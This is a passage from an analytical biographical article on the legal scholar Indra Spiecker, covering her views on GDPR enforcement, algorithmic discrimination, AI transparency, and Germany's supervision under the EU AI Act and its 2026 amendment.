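Ferda Ataman, the Federal Commissioner for Anti-Discrimination, presented the opinion in 2023 (Compliance Praxis, *Schutz vor digitaler Diskriminierung*, 2023). In June 2026 the government introduced a bill to amend the Act, and parts of it resemble what the two had asked for. The bill would extend the deadline for claims from two months to four, according to the family ministry (BMBFSFJ, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes FAQ*, 2026). It would also create a conciliation body at the Agency, but the government attributes this to two EU directives of 2024, so it may owe little to the opinion. The civil rights organisation GFF (2026) welcomed provisions in the April draft that would give the Agency a larger role in court proceedings.

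On 12 June the Bundesrat asked for effective protection from algorithmic discrimination and a review of the rules on proof. It cited Spiecker and Towfigh for its view that the current Act does not deal with the problem adequately. In its reply, the Bundesregierung (2026) shared the aim but saw no need to change Section 22 for now. It conceded that victims usually do not know how a system works. But where only one side can know the facts, German courts can already require that side to explain them, and the government wants to see how they apply this rule to algorithms. It also pointed to Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions.

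The government's reply does not really answer the opinion. Courts can develop the law only if people sue, and Spiecker and Towfigh had explained at length why people seldom do. Article 22 is of limited use when a program only prepares a decision that a person then makes. The government did leave open whether it would legislate later and whether equal treatment law would be the right place to do so.

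### Work for the academies

Spiecker joined acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, in 2016. She is listed as its "erste Juristin" in her CV at the University of Cologne, as its "first lawyer" in the university's English profile, and as its second lawyer in an author blurb. *Juristin* is the feminine form, so the German can mean that she was the first woman lawyer there. She could then have been the second lawyer overall, after a man, and "first lawyer" would be a mistranslation. Her profile at Normative Orders also gives 2016 as the year of her admission, but does not describe her as the first.

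She has belonged to a group on digitalisation at the Leopoldina, the National Academy of Sciences, since 2018. She and 18 others wrote *Digitalisierung und Demokratie* ("Digitalisation and Democracy", 2021), a 74-page statement that the Leopoldina issued with acatech and the Union of the German Academies. With so many authors, one cannot attribute particular recommendations to her. She had already published a long paper on parties, media and social structures as contexts of democracy in the 2018 proceedings of the German public law teachers' association.

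She also co-wrote Leopoldina discussion papers on digital tools against the pandemic (2021), on social media and the mental health of children and adolescents (2025), and on generative AI. Such papers represent their authors' views, and the Leopoldina distinguishes them from its statements.

The academies also run ESYS ("Energy Systems of the Future"), a joint initiative for a sustainable, secure and affordable energy supply. Her CV lists her as a member since 2017, and her university profile lists her as a director since 2018. The group writes short papers for a general audience, on topics including negative emissions (2022), hydrogen (2023) and the voluntary carbon market (2023). Its 2023 paper on fracking discusses whether fracking is an option for Germany, and the subtitle lists "uncertainties" alongside opportunities and risks. This is close to the problem of her habilitation thesis,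 since an authority may have to decide on a drilling permit before anyone knows all the effects.

### Court cases, hearings and advisory boards

Her work in court and parliament is much less well documented. According to her CV at the Universität zu Köln, she has represented parties before the Federal Constitutional Court, on digitalisation among other subjects, and has served as an expert for the Bundestag and its parliamentary groups. The CV names no case or hearing, and both claims rest on what she and her university say. In 2020 she and S. Bretthauer criticised the court's approach to interim relief and data protection in a Verfassungsblog post whose title translates as "Defenceless in Karlsruhe".

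The CV also lists many boards and committees, without dates or any indication of which she chaired. The most relevant to her field are those of the Weizenbaum Institute, which studies the networked society, and of Hesse's centre for responsible digitalisation. She has also advised the Fraunhofer Institute of Optronics, System Technologies and Image Exploitation, whose subject is close to her work on intelligent video surveillance. According to the CV, the Alfons and Gertrud Kassel Foundation gave her its Public Service Fellowship prize in 2023.

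## Cologne since 2024: enforcement of data protection law and the AI Act

In April 2024 Spiecker moved from Frankfurt to the law faculty in Cologne, where she holds the chair for the law of digitalisation and is managing director of the Institute for Digitalisation. Her CV at the Universität zu Köln calls the post a *Lehrstuhl des Rektorats* (a chair of the rectorate, the board that runs the university), which suggests that the university's leadership, and not the faculty alone, set it up. In October 2024 she still had the title of Goethe Research Professor in Frankfurt. According to her CV, she has also led a research group at Athene, the national research centre for applied cybersecurity, since 2021.

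In Cologne she joined ECONtribute, a research cluster that the universities of Bonn and Cologne have run since 2019. ECONtribute's *Cologne University Magazine* (2025) lists her as a member. The cluster's more than seventy researchers, most of them not lawyers, study markets where business, politics and society meet. The University of Cologne lists among her recent topics the conflict between data protection and freedom of research, and a possible European regime for access to data.

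### Is the GDPR over-enforced?

On 31 October 2024 Spiecker gave a lecture at Berkeley on whether authorities over-enforce the GDPR. Her answer was no.

Her argument starts from the premise that information is a common good. Many people can use the same information at once, and what one person discloses often concerns others. Someone who lets an app read an address book, for instance, hands over the numbers of friends who never agreed to it. People who consider only their own interests therefore tend to protect data too little. She then turns to the asymmetry of power between companies and individuals. A company knows what it does with the data and writes the terms, while users can only accept them or stay away.

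Violations are also hard to detect and prove. A company that copies data illegally leaves the original in place, so the people affected may not notice. Those who do notice something, such as a sudden wave of advertising calls, can seldom show which company passed on their number. Spiecker had found much the same difficulty in equal treatment law. If people can't enforce their rights themselves, the authorities have to do it, and her figures suggest that they do little enforcement.

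| | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | about 2,060 procedures | about €4.5 billion | about €2.2 million |
| Germany, 2023 (two authorities missing) | 377 fines | €5.0 million | about €13,000 |

Few actual fines are close to the European average. In 2023 EU authorities imposed nearly €2 billion in fines, according to Financier Worldwide's *European enforcement challenges* (2024), and the three largest, of €1.2 billion, €390 million and €345 million, made up almost all of it. The Irish authority imposed all three, two on Meta and one on TikTok. Germany has nearly a fifth of the EU's population but accounted for only about a quarter of one per cent of the total.

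This partly supports Spiecker, since fines are evidently small outside a few cases against very large companies. But the German share understates how active the German authorities are, because the Irish authority leads the cases against most big platforms. Fine totals also leave out the warnings, reprimands and orders that an authority can issue instead.

A more basic problem is that fines are hard to interpret without the number of violations. Suppose an unlawful use of data earns a company €100,000, and authorities discover one such case in fifty. The fine would have to exceed €5 million to make the practice unprofitable on average. If they discovered every case, a fine just above €100,000 would be enough. Nobody knows the discovery rate, for the reason Spiecker gives. Her figures could reflect weak enforcement, but they would look much the same if most companies obeyed the law.

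One of her slides mistakenly gives the fixed maximum fine as €20 billion. Under the GDPR, the maximum is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 4% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, which is why a fine on Meta can exceed €1 billion. The error doesn't affect her main figures, but every fine so far would look tiny beside a €20 billion maximum, so a listener who took the slide literally would have found her "no" easier to accept.

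Her slides also cite the European Court of Justice's judgment in case C-768/21, delivered a month earlier. Gibson Dunn's *European Data Privacy Newsletter* (2024) explains that an authority that establishes a data breach need not always use its corrective powers, in particular if a fine isn't necessary to remedy the breach and enforce the GDPR. The judgment helps her answer the charge of excess, because it lets authorities leave minor cases alone. It also means that a person whose rights a company has violated cannot insist on a fine.

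German authorities must now show that a company acted negligently or intentionally before they fine it. Covington's *GDPR enforcement trends in German privacy practice* (2024) predicts that the Berlin authority, which had worked with a looser standard, will find fines harder to justify, while authorities that had followed the stricter national rules will find them easier to justify.

The European total has passed €5 billion since the lecture, after the Irish authority fined Meta €251 million in December 2024 and TikTok €530 million in May 2025. Nearly all of the ten largest fines since 2018 have gone to technology and social media companies, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2025), although authorities became more confident about fining other sectors in 2024.

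Critics of enforcement complain more about uncertainty and cost than about the number of fines. The legal scholar Barczentewicz, in *A serious target for improving EU regulation*, accepts the GDPR's main provisions but argues that its enforcement structure has produced an absolutist reading of privacy. In his view, the European Data Protection Board preserves wide discretion for the authorities and gives companies little reliable guidance, which discourages innovation. EPICENTER's *Overregulation is the Enemy of Freedom* makes a free-market case against placing largely the same burden on firms of every size and imposing substantial fines for minor infringements. DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, calls the GDPR unsuitable for small and medium-sized firms and partly hostile to innovation.

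The average German fine of €13,000 is some evidence against the complaint about fines, though a small firm would notice such a sum. The complaint about uncertainty is harder to answer with Spiecker's figures, because they don't count companies that abandon a product on their lawyers' advice or spend heavily on compliance. Both sides could be right if careful firms spend too much on compliance while careless ones ignore the law without being penalized.

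### Hidden value judgements in AI

Spiecker's doubts about the EU's AI Act also concern enforcement. The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses such as social scoring, and sets stricter requirements for sensitive areas like health and critical infrastructure. It also requires that users be told when they are dealing with AI.

She wrote about the Commission's draft of the AI Act with A. Ebert in 2021. Later she worked with the philosopher Judith Simon and the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg on the Leopoldina's discussion paper on generative AI, which covers the technology's social and ethical challenges and looks critically at the Act. *Artificial lack of transparency*, an article by Voelkel in the Cologne University Magazine of May 2025, presents her views in the most detail.

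Voelkel had asked ChatGPT who Spiecker was. It described her as a scholar of computer science and artificial intelligence and left out that she is a lawyer, which an ordinary web search shows. Spiecker took this as an example of how hard it is to understand how AI reaches its results. A language model selects what counts as relevant and gives the most probable answer, which may not be correct. She could spot the mistake because it was about her, but most people who ask a question don't already know the answer.

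She sees considerable value judgements in how a system deals with gaps, uncertainty and contradictory information. In her earlier work on state decisions under uncertainty, she wanted legislators to set rules for such cases openly. The company that builds a chatbot makes these choices itself, and users cannot see them. The article's plainest example is the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which changes the subject when asked about the suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. Because users can easily notice this, a system that gives one kind of source more weight than another without telling them would be a better test of her point.

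She is also sceptical of "explainable AI", systems that give reasons for their results. Such an explanation starts from a decision already made and may only sound plausible. Voelkel's claim that it is impossible to determine whether the explanation is true goes too far. If a system gives low income as the reason for refusing a loan, a tester can raise only the income and see whether the result changes. Some simple models, such as short decision trees, can also be read directly. But the applicant who was refused the loan usually can't run such tests, so the objection holds for the people the law is supposed to protect.

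Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain AI-assisted decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Germany's implementing act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), allows fines of up to €50,000 for companies that fail to provide this explanation. If Spiecker is right, a company might meet this duty with an explanation that is convincing but wrong, and the person receiving it would have no way to detect the error.

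### Good rules and weak monitoring

Spiecker says of the Act's transparency rules, "That all sounds very good, but it is hardly feasible in practice." In her view, they lack clear standards of content and effective monitoring, which is needed because individuals cannot check whether companies comply. For example, readers can learn something about a picture's origin from a "made with AI" label, but nothing about the choices behind the picture, and they can learn nothing from a missing label.

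She nevertheless considers the Act a very important step and a starting point for later improvement. She hopes for a "Brussels effect", in which other parts of the world adopt European rules because the European market is so large. Voelkel gives the example of Brazil, where experts drew on the AI Act for their own draft law. One draft law is weak evidence of a worldwide effect. If the Act is as hard to enforce as Spiecker thinks, a country that copies its text will also have trouble enforcing it.

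In December 2024 she discussed whether EU regulation holds back innovation in the ECONtribute podcast *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In the magazine, she answered with an example from environmental law. Germany introduced relatively strict rules early, and its companies developed filters to meet them. When Chinese cities later looked for ways to deal with smog, they found German technology on the world market.

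The example shows that regulation can create an industry. This worked because other countries came to need the same product and anyone can see smog. Demand for systems that audit AI or protect privacy may develop in the same way, but value judgements are harder to see than dirty air. The example also leaves out companies that moved away or never started. Research on the GDPR doesn't settle the question either. In *Innovation and the GDPR*, Martin and von Grafenstein reviewed the empirical economic studies and found that economists had studied the subject surprisingly little and that some of the better-known papers had significant flaws.

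### Who should supervise AI in Germany?

The AI Act leaves much of its enforcement to national authorities. Germany's last coalition government had leaned towards the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which promotes competition in telecommunications and other network industries. Spiecker favoured the other candidate, the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection, because she sees AI less as network infrastructure than as a technology that puts human autonomy, freedom and possibly democracy in question. She said the choice should also depend on whether the state could enforce the rules with its existing resources.

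Her first argument describes the stakes well but doesn't quite support her conclusion. A faulty AI component in a machine can injure someone without processing any personal data, and invented news can harm democracy without violating anyone's data protection rights. The government based its counter-argument on the form of the AI Act, which works largely like product safety law and sets requirements that a provider must meet before selling a system. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 16*, the ministry said in its draft that data protection authorities lacked experience with product regulation and that it wanted to avoid splitting responsibility among several bodies.

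The coalition collapsed in late 2024, and Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its authorities, as the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* explains. In September the new government chose the Network Agency in its draft. Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, replied in a press release that the data protection authorities already had the skills and structures for areas that affect fundamental rights. She also called it unconstitutional for a federal agency to supervise how state authorities use AI for their own tasks (Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte, 2025).

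In October the authorities' joint conference, the Datenschutzkonferenz, objected to the draft in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). It argued that the authorities would remain responsible for the same systems under data protection law, so the draft would create the duplicate structures it was supposed to avoid. This argument is strong where police or immigration offices use AI, because these offices almost always process personal data, but the authorities were also asking for powers for themselves. Speaking from the standpoint of business, Kilian (2026) told the Bundestag that the Network Agency was the right choice because effective enforcement required uniform supervision.

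The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June 2026, and the Network Agency took up its new role on 29 July. It is responsible wherever the law doesn't name another body, but there are many exceptions:

- The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI connected with the financial activities it already regulates.
- Existing product safety authorities keep their products.
- The states supervise AI used by their own public bodies, which meets the constitutional objection from Berlin.

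The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) calls this a hybrid approach that puts oversight where the expertise is. The Bundestag (2026) still wants to pursue a "one-stop shop", and its digital committee will discuss the law's application with outside experts every six months.

For high-risk AI in policing, migration and justice, the law sets up an independent chamber that may not take instructions from anyone. The AI Act allows a country to assign these systems either to its data protection authorities or to another body with comparable independence, and Germany chose the second option. The chamber's three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Network Agency, who must be completely independent in this role while running an agency in a ministry's portfolio. The chamber must report to the Bundestag every year. Data protection authorities have to be involved only where their own remit is affected.

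Two other provisions are relevant to Spiecker's worry about weak monitoring. The German law exempts public authorities from fines, even though they use AI in some of the riskiest ways. If the Network Agency suspects that a federal tax or customs authority has broken the AI Act in administering taxes, it can use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the agency and the ministry don't agree in time, the case passes to the ministry, which then supervises part of its own administration.

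Spiecker lost the argument over which authority should be the main supervisor, but the data protection authorities remain important because the GDPR still applies whenever an AI system processes personal data. According to *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, a post on the data protection consultancy blog Dr. Datenschutz, they usually matter more than the Network Agency to companies that use AI. The consultancy has an interest in saying so, but the AI Act's timetable supports the claim for now.

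### The 2026 amendment

The EU changed that timetable two days before the German law took effect. The Commission had proposed the amendment in November 2025 as part of a larger package on digital law. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It mainly postpones deadlines. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review reports. The rules for AI built into regulated products apply from 2028.

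The reasons given in the Council of the European Union's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026) partly support Spiecker's 2025 criticism. Technical standards that would have helped providers meet their duties were late, as were the national authorities and the bodies that assess compliance. The standards she found lacking are probably broader than these technical ones, but in both cases the Act imposed requirements on companies without making clear enough how to meet them.

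The amendment also loosens some rules and tightens others. Companies now only have to take measures to promote their staff's knowledge of AI, whereas before they had to ensure that it was sufficient. A narrower definition of "safety component" is meant to keep harmless product functions, such as convenience features, out of the high-risk category. The amendment bans AI systems made to produce sexual images of people without their consent or depictions of child sexual abuse, as well as systems that foreseeably do so and lack adequate safeguards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, gets a larger role in enforcement.

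One change affects both of Spiecker's main subjects, data protection and discrimination. To find out whether a program disadvantages people of a certain origin, a company may need to know the origin of its test subjects, and the GDPR gives such data special protection. The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data in exceptional cases. The amendment extends this to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI, but only where strictly necessary and with the same safeguards. More companies can now look for bias, but they will also hold more sensitive data.

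The Commission's package also includes changes to the GDPR. In early 2026, the Bundesrat warned in a Bundestag document that a new definition of personal data would remove pseudonymised data from the GDPR's protection. It also strongly criticised new exceptions for training AI on sensitive data. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the consumer federation vzbv wanted to keep the existing level of protection, while DIHK complained that the reforms omitted fundamental changes it considered urgent.

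Spiecker does not appear to have commented publicly on these proposals or on the amendment of the AI Act. Her most closely related recent publication is a 2025 article on the future of ePrivacy, the EU's separate rules on the confidentiality of electronic communications. She wrote it with Amelie Sluiter, Annika Selzer, Sebastian Bretthauer and Ria von Knorre, according to a list published by EMR, an institute for European media law.
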